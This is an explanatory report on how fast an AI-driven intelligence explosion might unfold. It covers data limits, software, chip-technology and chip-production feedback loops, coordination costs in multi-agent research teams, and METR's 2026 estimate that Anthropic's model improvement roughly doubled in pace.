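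Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks data will definitely slow a takeoff. AI research takes many skills that people learn through experience, from designing experiments to running huge clusters and manufacturing chips. Much of that knowledge is in people's heads, and some depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and describing their work aloud. He suspects that developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt to learn from them would fail, and that delays like these would lengthen a takeoff by several years.

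Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for leading AI companies. A model practises tasks in these environments and receives a score. His experience is closer to Reed's view. To train models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, his company needs experts in attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire. He warned that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop." The employee at the workshop described by Toner and colleagues generated around a thousand environments with AI tools. That is hard to reconcile with McIntyre's experience unless many of them were simple or of poor quality, and their number doesn't show how much a model can learn from them.

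I think Reed's argument is stronger for making chips than for improving software. AI companies have detailed records of their own code, experiments and results, and their agents add to these every day. An agent can often change a training method, see whether the model improves and learn from the outcome. TSMC's knowledge belongs to another company, and a mistake in a chip factory takes much longer to discover. A loop confined to software could therefore continue for some time without the data that Reed considers hardest to get.

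To learn to judge which large research projects are worth pursuing, a model needs examples of how large projects turn out, and each project provides only a few. Producing 10,000 results costs $100,000 if each experiment uses $10 of computing, but $1 billion if each uses $100,000. The shortage of data for this skill is therefore largely a shortage of computing, and it would ease if lessons from small experiments applied to large ones.

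Data might also limit what an explosion affects. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely in the near term to accelerate at narrow, easily checked tasks, such as optimising algorithms, than across the whole economy. AI could then improve rapidly at parts of its own development but only slowly at work that depends on scarce real-world data. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, the breakthrough Davidson is counting on, and its progress could then quickly spread to other fields.

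## Software-only loops and whole-technology loops

A shortage of chips can hold back AI research, but AI can also help to make chips. When Drexler listed the loosely connected tasks of AI research in 2019, he included chip design alongside training algorithms and benchmarks, so his feedback loop covered hardware as well as software. Hardware improvements take much longer to arrive, though. A developer can use a better model for research almost as soon as it is finished, but a better chip doesn't help until a factory has made it in quantity and someone has installed it in a data centre with enough electricity.

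*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops by what AI improves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training methods and data. In the chip technology loop, AI improves chip quality by doing the research of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (manufacturing) and ASML (the machines that print circuits). In the chip production loop, AI and robots increase the number of chips by building and running factories. Better or more plentiful chips speed up AI research even if software stays the same, because they allow larger training runs, more experiments and more copies of each AI researcher.

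### One turn of each loop

Each round of the software loop begins with ideas for improving a model. AI agents write the code, test it in small experiments and combine the changes that work. The company then trains a new model, which takes about three months at the frontier, and uses it for the next round. The inputs are chips, electricity and data, and nobody has to build anything physical.

In the chip technology loop, engineers choose a design, write its logic, check that the logic is correct and arrange it on silicon. They send the finished design to a manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The factory prints the circuits layer by layer, and other companies may package the chips with memory, test them and build them into servers. The chips can run the AI that helps design their successors only after these steps are finished.

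Davidson and colleagues estimate that a chip factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but that replacing the existing stock of chips takes far longer. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, which suggests that factories would need about a year to make as many chips as already existed.

Suppose the world has 100 chips, and factories that make 100 more each year switch immediately to a design that is twice as fast. After three months, the 25 new chips bring total computing power to the equivalent of 150 old chips, compared with 125 if the factories had kept the old design. After a year, the totals are 300 and 200. Doubling chip speed has therefore raised total computing power by only 20% after three months and 50% after a year. One company could benefit sooner by reserving the new chips for its largest training runs.

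Other improvements in chip technology take longer. If ASML invents a better machine for printing chips, it has to build the machine, and a manufacturer has to install it in a factory before it prints any chips. Advances in materials can take longer still.

The chip production loop has the most physical steps. People or robots have to mine and refine materials, make the manufacturing equipment, build the factory, install the equipment and adjust it until enough of the chips work. A new factory takes years to build. The chips then need memory, which was in short supply in 2026, as well as a site, cooling and power. These inputs can't easily replace one another, so a company with plenty of processors but no grid connection can't use them until it has power.

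Better chips can ease the energy limit. If a data centre has a fixed power supply, chips that do twice as much work per watt let it do twice as much computing without a new connection. Better software can do the same without replacing the chips. Neither helps a company that has no site, and using AI to write a planning application faster doesn't make the local authority decide sooner.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the work in the same order, with software first, then chip technology, then chip production. Chip research is more varied than software research and needs physical experiments, and much of its data is harder to collect. Chip production also needs capable robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to advance. Chan and colleagues focus on software for similar reasons, though they note that AI already helps to design chips and might speed up the development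 of robots to make them.

### AI in chip design

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows how much AI might shorten the design stage. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it and the chipmaker Broadcom had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believed was a record for an advanced chip built for a specific purpose. According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip from scratch typically takes 18 months to two years. In a later account of the chip's first results, OpenAI wrote that AI had explored possible implementations and shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification. All About Circuits reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was very surprised by how much time the models had saved.

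It is hard to tell how much of the saving came from AI. OpenAI's announcement also credits Broadcom's expertise and close work between the hardware and software teams. Broadcom reuses logic from one custom chip to the next, which saves time with or without AI. The nine-month figure also excludes the earliest work. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs for the newsletter SemiAnalysis, count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out.

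They date the start of the project to mid-2024, which puts tape-out in late 2025. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026 and more capacity in 2027. So roughly a year passed between the finished design and the first few systems, and a large supply was further off.

This delay limits how much a faster design stage can speed up each turn of the loop. Suppose design takes 18 months and the path from tape-out to the first systems takes 12. Cutting design to nine months would shorten the turn from 30 months to 21, and even instant design would still leave a turn of 12 months.

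Jalapeño also isn't built for training new models, so OpenAI still depended on Nvidia and others for that. But AI research agents are already trained, so a chip that runs them cheaply could expand the AI workforce. It would help less with experiments that involve training.

AI is also entering chip design through ordinary commercial tools. Downing reports in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* that the suppliers Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens all offer AI agents for chip design, though they claim different degrees of autonomy. The agents largely run on Nvidia's technology and still depend on older design tools. Synopsys's new platform has seven specialised agents that work alongside its customers' own models and agents, and it was due for general release by the end of the year, according to Downing's *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using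 AI* (2026). This is close to Drexler's description of specialised services from several companies each doing part of the work. An improvement in these commercial tools can also reach many chip designers at once.

### Three types of intelligence explosion

Davidson and colleagues combine the loops into three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion needs only the software loop, an AI-technology explosion also needs the chip technology loop, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. Effective computing counts software gains as if they were extra chips.

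| Type of explosion | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible growth in effective computing | Where power would probably lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 50% | 10¹² | The owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| AI-technology | about 75% | 10¹⁸ | The same owners, with influence for chip suppliers in allied countries |
| Full-stack | about 90% | 10²³ | Many companies and countries across the industrial economy |

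The 50% for software is a little below the 60% in Forethought's simulation. The estimate for chip technology alone is 65%. Historically, each doubling of the resources devoted to hardware research produced about five doublings in computing power per dollar. Those resources include laboratories and equipment as well as researchers, so AI labour alone would achieve less. Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits, but the authors still think more than one doubling is likely.

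For chip production on its own, the estimate is 80%, because robots that can build everything they need can also build more robots. Twice as many robots can produce twice as much, and output more than doubles if their design improves at all. Scarce materials could slow this, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

These chances assume that AI has fully automated the relevant work, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Those omissions matter most for the 90% figure, because factories, mines and power stations need more permits than a training run does. Building them also involves such varied work that people would probably still do some of it long after AI had fully automated software research. The full-stack loop is the most likely to accelerate once AI and robots can do everything, but it will probably take the longest to reach that point.

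Estimates of the limits on growth are even more speculative. The software estimate uses the same comparison with human learning as Forethought's simulation, but starts from an AI that takes ten times as much computing to train. Matching human efficiency would then bring a gain of 10⁵, and the authors guess that a further factor of 10⁷ might be possible. Chips could improve about 100-fold with current technology and about a millionfold near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy physically required for ordinary computing. Chip production could grow by a factor of 10⁵ using energy captured on Earth, and by another factor of 10⁹ using all the energy the sun emits.

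A thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that continued, improvements in software could yield about four such advances, improvements in chip technology two more, and increased chip production another two to five.

A software explosion would concentrate power the most, because whoever had the most chips and the best algorithms could pull ahead without anyone else's help. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would involve mining, construction and energy, and might favour China and the Gulf states, where governments can expand industry quickly. But the explosions could happen one after another, and a large software explosion might concentrate power before the broader industrial base became important.

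The authors consider three sequences fairly plausible. In the gradual one, software and chip technology together are too weak to accelerate progress, and a full-stack explosion starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 before becoming extremely fast. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows, and hardware later causes a second acceleration. In the rapid one, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens hardware delays so much that progress never noticeably slows.

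### Early pace and later extent

A loop with short turns can lead at first and then fall behind, as in this invented example. Each software turn takes three months. The first raises AI ability by 50%, and each later gain is a fifth smaller than the one before, so the second is 40% and the third is 32%. Each hardware turn takes 24 months and multiplies ability by four. Ability starts at 1 in both loops, and neither loop affects the other.

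| Time | Software loop | Hardware loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 | 1 |
| 2 years | 6.1 | 4 |
| 3 years | 7.8 | 4 |
| 4 years | 8.6 | 16 |
| 6 years | 9.1 | 64 |

The hardware loop produces nothing for the first year, while software more than triples. Software is still ahead after two years, but it has already made most of its possible gains and will never exceed 9.2. After four years, the hardware loop is almost twice as far along as software. A narrow loop can therefore set the early pace of a takeoff, while a broader one determines how far it goes.

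This result depends most on how quickly the software gains shrink. If each gain is only a tenth smaller than the last, software reaches 35 after four years, more than double the hardware figure, and hardware doesn't overtake it until the sixth year. If the gains don't shrink at all, hardware never catches up.

The example also assumes that hardware keeps improving fourfold every turn. If chips can improve only 100-fold with current technology, better designs alone could support little more than three such turns. After that, the gains would have to come from a new kind of chip or from making many more chips. Epoch AI found that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months, so fourfold growth in two years is not especially fast for the total supply. But people and their investments produced most of that growth, and it may not continue at the same rate.

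Finally, each hardware turn in the example begins when the last one ends, whereas chip designers overlap them. Axios reported that OpenAI was deep in development of its second chip, and had begun planning a third, before it had many units of the first. If a company starts a new two-year project every year, it gets a new chip every year. Hardware then improves faster, but the loop isn't any shorter, because the second project is already half finished when the first chip arrives and can start running AI to help with it.

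AI might shorten the hardware delays themselves. Davidson and colleagues suggest that effective computing could conceivably come to double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. One of their reasons is that fruit flies, whose brains are small biological computers, can double their numbers in days. This shows that physics allows computing hardware to reproduce quickly. It is much weaker evidence about chip factories, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software and chip factories, unlike flies, depend on a supply chain that crosses several continents.

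### When neither loop is enough alone

In the example, the two loops ran separately. In reality, better software would make AI chip designers more capable, and better chips would run more AI software researchers. This interaction can sustain acceleration even if each loop would fade on its own.

Suppose AI does all the research in both software and hardware. The size of the AI workforce depends on software multiplied by hardware, since better software lets each chip run more researchers and better hardware supplies more computing power. Let r be 0.7 for software and 0.6 for hardware, so that doubling cumulative research in a field produces 0.7 or 0.6 doublings of the workforce. If only software improves, each doubling of the workforce takes about 35% longer than the one before. If only hardware improves, each takes about 59% longer. If both improve, doubling cumulative research in each field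 produces 1.3 doublings of the workforce. This is above the threshold of 1, so each doubling of the workforce takes about 15% less time than the one before.

If AI does only part of the research, a simple version of the condition for acceleration is:

(software share × software r) + (hardware share × hardware r) > 1

Each share is the fraction of research in that field that is automated. As in the earlier formula for software, this assumes that AI can partly replace the remaining human work, and it ignores delays.

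If hardware research has high returns, automating a little of it can make up for a software loop that is too weak on its own. Suppose AI does all software research but r for software is 0.8, below the threshold of 1. If the historical figure of five doublings applied to AI labour, automating just 5% of hardware research would add 0.25 and bring the total to 1.05. If the true figure for AI labour were half as large, automating 5% would bring the total only to about 0.93, and AI would have to do more than 8% of hardware research to pass the threshold.

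Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, using a more general model in which research in each part of the economy can make research elsewhere more productive. In one simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. They also find that hard-to-automate tasks don't overturn the result if automation advances quickly enough.

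Since growth can't become infinite, the simulation is better evidence for the interaction than for the date. Six years would also allow only three 24-month hardware cycles. Chips could contribute much to such a fast acceleration only if they improved in smaller, more frequent steps, or if AI shortened the cycles considerably.

Their model contains a second kind of feedback through money. AI that produces more value earns more income, which companies can spend on further research. Cunningham and colleagues include a similar loop, in which higher output pays for more chips and data, which might relieve shortages of both. OpenAI described the same cycle when it announced Jalapeño, with better models leading to better products, more customers and more revenue to reinvest in infrastructure.

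This economic loop can expand the supply of chips before AI does any chip research, because the money can pay human engineers and builders. A strictly software-only takeoff would therefore have to finish before much of that money turned into new hardware. The spending is still subject to the same physical delays as the rest of the hardware loop. When memory is scarce, a company with more revenue can outbid other buyers for the existing supply, but the total supply grows only as fast as manufacturers can add capacity.

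## Coordination costs in pipelines and in integrated agents

Better software and more chips both let a company run more AI researchers, but a larger group gets more done only if its members can divide the work and combine their results. Drexler pictured a decomposed pipeline, in which separate specialised systems each do one research task and pass on the result. The alternative is an integrated research agent, a single system that carries a project from idea to result. One example is Sakana AI's The AI Scientist, which generates ideas, runs experiments, writes papers and reviews them.

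### One project done two ways

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether training a model on easy examples before hard ones takes less compute. Testing this requires sorting the training data (3 hours), writing the training code (4 hours), running the comparison (2 hours) and analysing the results (1 hour). An integrated agent does these jobs one after another and finishes in 10 hours.

In a pipeline, a planning system first spends an hour writing instructions. One service then sorts the data while another writes the code, and both are ready four hours later. Checking the two pieces and fitting them together takes another hour, and the run and analysis take three more, for a total of nine hours.

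That saving depends on good instructions. If the planner's instructions omit the requirement that both models see the same examples overall, the data service might drop the hardest ones. The laboratory then has to sort the data again and repeat the run and the analysis, which adds six hours. If this happens in more than one project in six, the pipeline is slower on average.

An integrated agent is less likely to make this mistake, because the system that sorts the data also has information about the experiment's purpose. But a model can process only a limited amount of text, its context, at once. On a long project, the agent has to condense its earlier notes, and *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) cites evidence that this can silently remove a task's constraints. The agent also has the same blind spots at every step. If it uses the wrong criteria for a fair comparison, it will design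 the experiment badly and then approve the result.

A pipeline can work on several projects at once. Integrated agents can do the same without handoffs if the laboratory gives each one its own project. Human organisations specialise partly because people take years to train, but a developer can copy a general model with all its skills. The pipeline's remaining advantages are that it can finish a single project sooner and can use the best or cheapest tool for each task.

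*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the choice between one agent and several. An agent fails more often as its context fills up, while a fresh agent starts with a clear context but needs a handoff. In a hypothetical example, a fresh agent fails at 1% of steps, and the handoff penalty is equivalent to adding two percentage points to that rate. If a full context raises the failure rate only to 2%, one agent is better however long the project lasts. If the rate rises to 6%, splitting the work is better once the project is long enough. Better handling of long contexts therefore strengthens the case for integrated agents, and a smaller handoff penalty strengthens the case for teams.

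### Links, layers and a ceiling

If n workers must all keep in touch with one another, they have n(n − 1)/2 links to maintain. Ten workers have 45 links, 100 have 4,950 and 1,000 have 499,500. In a hierarchy where each manager oversees ten others, 1,000 workers need 111 managers in three layers, but only 1,110 links. However, a finding may have to travel up three layers and back down three to reach the worker who needs it. If each of those six handoffs preserves 95% of the relevant detail, about 74% arrives.

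Workers can bypass the managers by writing to a shared database, but then they have to find what matters in it. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If 1,000 agents each wrote one 500-token note an hour, an agent would have to read 500,000 tokens an hour to keep up with all of them.

The best structure depends on the work. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents working on formal proofs had only messaging tools. They settled into two tiers, with about a dozen helpers acting as sub-leads. The same model kept a flat structure when it worked on a knowledge base.

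Research has a further problem, which is that repeated work is nearly worthless. Two factories with the same design make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one team. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this into a model of takeoff. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, defines effective research input as whichever of two things is scarcer:

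effective research input = min(raw research input, parallelisation technology)

Raw input means the available researchers and computing. Parallelisation technology is whatever lets them divide research, work at the same time and combine the results. One example is an accurate factory simulator, which lets engineers test many changes at once.

Earlier models already allowed for researchers getting in each other's way. Under Forethought's median assumption, a thousand times as many researchers make progress about 8 times as fast, and a million times as many about 63 times as fast. Each additional researcher contributes less, but enough of them could make progress at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, because no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In Trammell's model, only a limited number of researchers are useful at any moment, and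 the rest add nothing until coordination improves.

The effect on an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly this ceiling rises. Suppose AI does all the research and the ceiling is what limits it. If the useful workforce grows as S^b, where S is the level of software and b is at most 1, the earlier formula for doubling times becomes:

next doubling time = previous doubling time × 2^(1/r − b)

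The table uses an r of 1.5.

| Growth in useful workforce when software doubles | b | Time for each doubling of software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 21% shorter than the last | Explosion, as in the usual model |
| 74% | 0.8 | 9% shorter | Slower explosion |
| 59% | 0.67 | unchanged | Steady exponential growth |
| 41% | 0.5 | 12% longer | Slowing growth |

Trammell still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but argues that past returns to research on their own can't settle the question, because nobody has measured how quickly the ceiling rises. A laboratory could start by giving ever larger groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to see when extra agents only duplicate work.

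Replacing people with AI should cause a one-time, probably large, increase in how much research can usefully run in parallel. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can exchange code and records without years of education. But they share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Some work can't run in parallel however well the researchers cooperate. For example, each step of a training run needs the result of the previous step.

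### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Agent teams often look better than they are because they use more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra computing. In one study, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, and five agents that debated the question were right 71.5% of the time. But a majority vote among those five agents before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, so the debate used more computing and lowered accuracy. Across the nine studies, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than alternatives that had several attempts or a matched budget, and they scored lower in eight of the nine.

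Debate can reduce accuracy because agents talk each other out of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose each round corrects 20% of the wrong answers and spoils 10% of the right ones. After one round, a team that starts 80% right falls to 76%, and a team that starts 50% right rises to 55%. With more rounds at these rates, both approach 67%, so debate lowers accuracy for teams that start above that level and raises it for weaker teams.

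In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of multi-agent team the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require several linked facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. They argue that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the context its sender wrote it from, so a perfect reader of the full context never does worse than a reader of the messages. Real models read long or cluttered contexts imperfectly, so a well-designed team may match a single agent in those cases.

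Answering these questions is much simpler than doing research, where agents use tools and respond to what happens. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, team structure and interactive task, again with matched compute budgets. The table gives the results for five of the six tasks.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Relative change with a team, from worst to best structure |
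|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% to +6% |
| Fixing software faults | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-based game | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The average effect over all six tasks was close to zero. Teams did well at financial analysis because one agent could study regulation while others read company filings or assessed operations. In the game, a single agent could make an item in three steps: looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting. A team split recipe research, checking the inventory and crafting among three agents, but only the crafting agent was necessary.

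Coordination also used up the budget by adding turns of reasoning. A single agent averaged 7 turns, a team with a central coordinator averaged 28, and a team with a coordinator whose members could also contact each other directly averaged 44. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, which would leave very little thought for each turn. Teams also helped less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time.

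Errors spread most in teams that combined their members' work without checking it. By a measure based on records of the agents' work, these teams amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about 4-fold when a coordinator checked the work first. Final failure rates differed less, at 53% for single agents, 63% for unchecked teams and 54% for coordinated teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Stoica and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 1,600 records of teams at work and also found inadequate checking. Their other two categories of failure were poor system design and misalignment between agents.

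These experiments are weak evidence about long research projects because the newest models that Kim and colleagues tested were from 2025 and the average attempt used only 4,800 tokens of reasoning. The findings also conflict. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared debate and other methods on matched budgets and found that teams did better, with extra computing helping most on harder tasks.

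Some of the experiments on AI research are more favourable to teams. In *AutoScientists* (2026), agents that organised themselves into groups improved a small language model's training as much in 34 experiments as a single agent did in 65. When both started from a well-tuned version, the team found seven improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and it never proposed the first change that worked for the team. However, a team may need a larger budget for the same number of experiments, because it may use more tokens deciding what to try.

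Trying a wider range of ideas doesn't always improve results. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks and found no link between performance and either the diversity of their solutions or the amount of computing they used. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that single agents and parallel teams both stopped making progress before their budgets ran out, and that long histories made an agent's proposals more conservative. Teams that shared their progress and periodically restarted from the best result so far outperformed strong parallel agents by about 10% on average. A long memory can therefore limit an integrated agent's progress even when it is accurate.

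During a takeoff, finishing sooner may justify wasting some computing. In robotics, *ENPIRE* (2026) found that adding pairs of agents and robots greatly shortened the time to find a successful training recipe. But when AI research depends on a fixed stock of chips, the tokens agents use to coordinate leave less computing for experiments.

### Where merging is cheap

The most impressive work by large teams of agents in 2026 was in formal mathematics. In August, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They wrote it in Lean, a language that lets software verify mathematical reasoning. The proof contains about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code.

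Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform whose developers included members of Columbia University's DAPLab. Prove2Me links each theorem to the smaller statements needed to prove it, so an agent can see which pieces are ready to work on. It also keeps statements and proofs in separate files, which lets many agents work without editing the same text.

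Lean removes most of the coordination work that slowed the pipeline in the data-sorting example. A theorem's statement specifies exactly what an agent has to prove, and Lean checks the proof. Other agents can then use the theorem without reading its proof, so they need hardly any context from whoever wrote it. Combining two correct proofs takes little effort, unlike combining two correct pieces of ordinary research, which may rest on incompatible assumptions.

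An agent could still be given a false statement and might waste days trying to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked each other's statements first and caught several false ones early. Lean couldn't check the plan either. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that the proposed proof relied on a result expected to take months.

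In November, Martin and colleagues (2026) described a second run, with 1,000 agents, in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. One agent led, the others helped, and they shared a general-purpose database instead of using Prove2Me. The run took 28.7 hours, about a ninth of the original time, and used a third as many tokens. This doesn't show that having more agents produced the gain, because the team also had a newer model, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The lower token count suggests that the model and the head start account for much of the gain. Scale also caused ordinary technical problems: more than half of the earlier 100-agent runs on a single shared machine had to stop or restart.

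The same approach has worked on a much smaller budget. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions and collaborating entirely through Prove2Me formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days. The theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

These projects all formalised proofs that people had already found, so the agents had a rough outline to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, told The Next Web that we learn nothing about mathematics itself from the result. AI research usually has neither a known outline nor a perfect checker. It comes closest to having them when trials take few resources and the agents can't alter the measure of success. Under those conditions, the specialist agents in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and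 Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) ran 1,197 experiments without people choosing the proposals, and improved three training recipes by 0.8%, 4.6% and 38.7%.

Large software projects fall in between. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run) for about $20,000. The agents had a clear test of whether the compiler worked, which was to build the core of the Linux operating system with it. Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, ran a much larger swarm and found that planner agents unknowingly built the same concept in different ways or repeatedly overwrote each other's changes to the same files. Merging software couldn't resolve these design disagreements, so Cursor had its agents record their decisions in shared documents.

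### Services or one system

Drexler argued that developers build broad abilities best by combining focused ones, and that real engineering tasks favour a fine-grained division of work. Some evidence supports this. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents worked together efficiently when they could treat each other as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, which is close to Drexler's definition of a service. They did worse as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) found that agents wrote faster code for graphics chips when they had specialised roles and shared their experience than when they only shared it. The improvement ranged from 1.3% to 33.9%. But the agents all ran on the same underlying model, so this is better evidence for dividing labour than for building separate tools.

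The case for integration is that research depends on context that is hard to write down. An analyst who knows that an engineer restarted a training run halfway through will interpret a sudden dip in the results differently from one who doesn't. In Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents struggled to combine information held by different members. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the study, reports that the groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information could. Sharing information is even harder when agents serve different users. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with giving all users the same one. The separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings, though a designated leader and clear priorities helped when they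 shared a budget.

The better arrangement probably depends on how much an agent working on one task needs to know about the others. Anthropic's search for security flaws, for example, is easy to divide among agents. According to 冷眸, 45 coordinated agents found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million. Much of the difference came from the coordinated agents searching more code. Within the same core directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw, and only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. Designing a new kind of model is harder to divide. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026), a team of expert agents that conferred before running code was more prone to breakdowns than agents exploring separately, but better suited to complex redesigns when it had enough compute.

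A team of copies of one general model is neither clearly a pipeline nor clearly an integrated agent. By Drexler's functional definition, a thousand copies of Claude doing bounded tasks are a thousand services. Each copy has its own context, so handoffs between them still take extra work. But the copies share learned parameters, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

If the team behaves mainly like a set of services, takeoff should be smoother and slower, because developers have to improve many tools and the connections between them. If it behaves mainly like one system, each new model could speed up every stage of research at once, making progress faster and more uneven. The number of useful researchers is limited in both cases, but better models might raise that limit by needing less help to coordinate.

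The two Fermat runs give mixed evidence about how much coordination matters. In August, a better coordination platform, rather than a better model, turned failed attempts into a complete proof. By November, a newer model could manage with a general-purpose database, although it had a head start. If models keep getting better at organising large teams on problems without a proof checker, coordination costs would do less to slow an explosion.

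## Measured acceleration of AI research by late 2026

AI labour should speed up research, while scarce chips, slow checking and poor coordination hold it back. METR tried to measure the net effect at Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not request or receive access to the models.

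METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR's team was not unanimous (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

### The index behind the estimate

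The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of doing the analysis. Much of the spread came from assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

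Those assumptions can affect whether progress appears to have accelerated. Suppose an index ranks tasks by difficulty, and a company's best model climbs from level 10 to level 15 in one year and from 15 to 25 in the next. Its rate of progress seems to have doubled. But if the levels above 15 are only half as far apart as the lower ones, the model improved by the same amount each year.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's.

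METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

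Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Chips, benchmarks and one-off jumps

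A company that suddenly trained its models on many more chips would get better models without doing better research. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

Tuning to benchmarks is harder to rule out. A developer can raise its scores by training on similar tasks, without improving its models much at anything else. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune less than its competitors, but the acceleration is measured against Anthropic's own past. If Anthropic tuned its models more in 2026 than in 2024, the index would exaggerate the change, even if every competitor tuned more than Anthropic did.

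The tests are also getting too easy. Once a model passes nearly every task in a benchmark, its score can barely rise further, which could hide some of the acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had the same difficulty when they evaluated public models for METR. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

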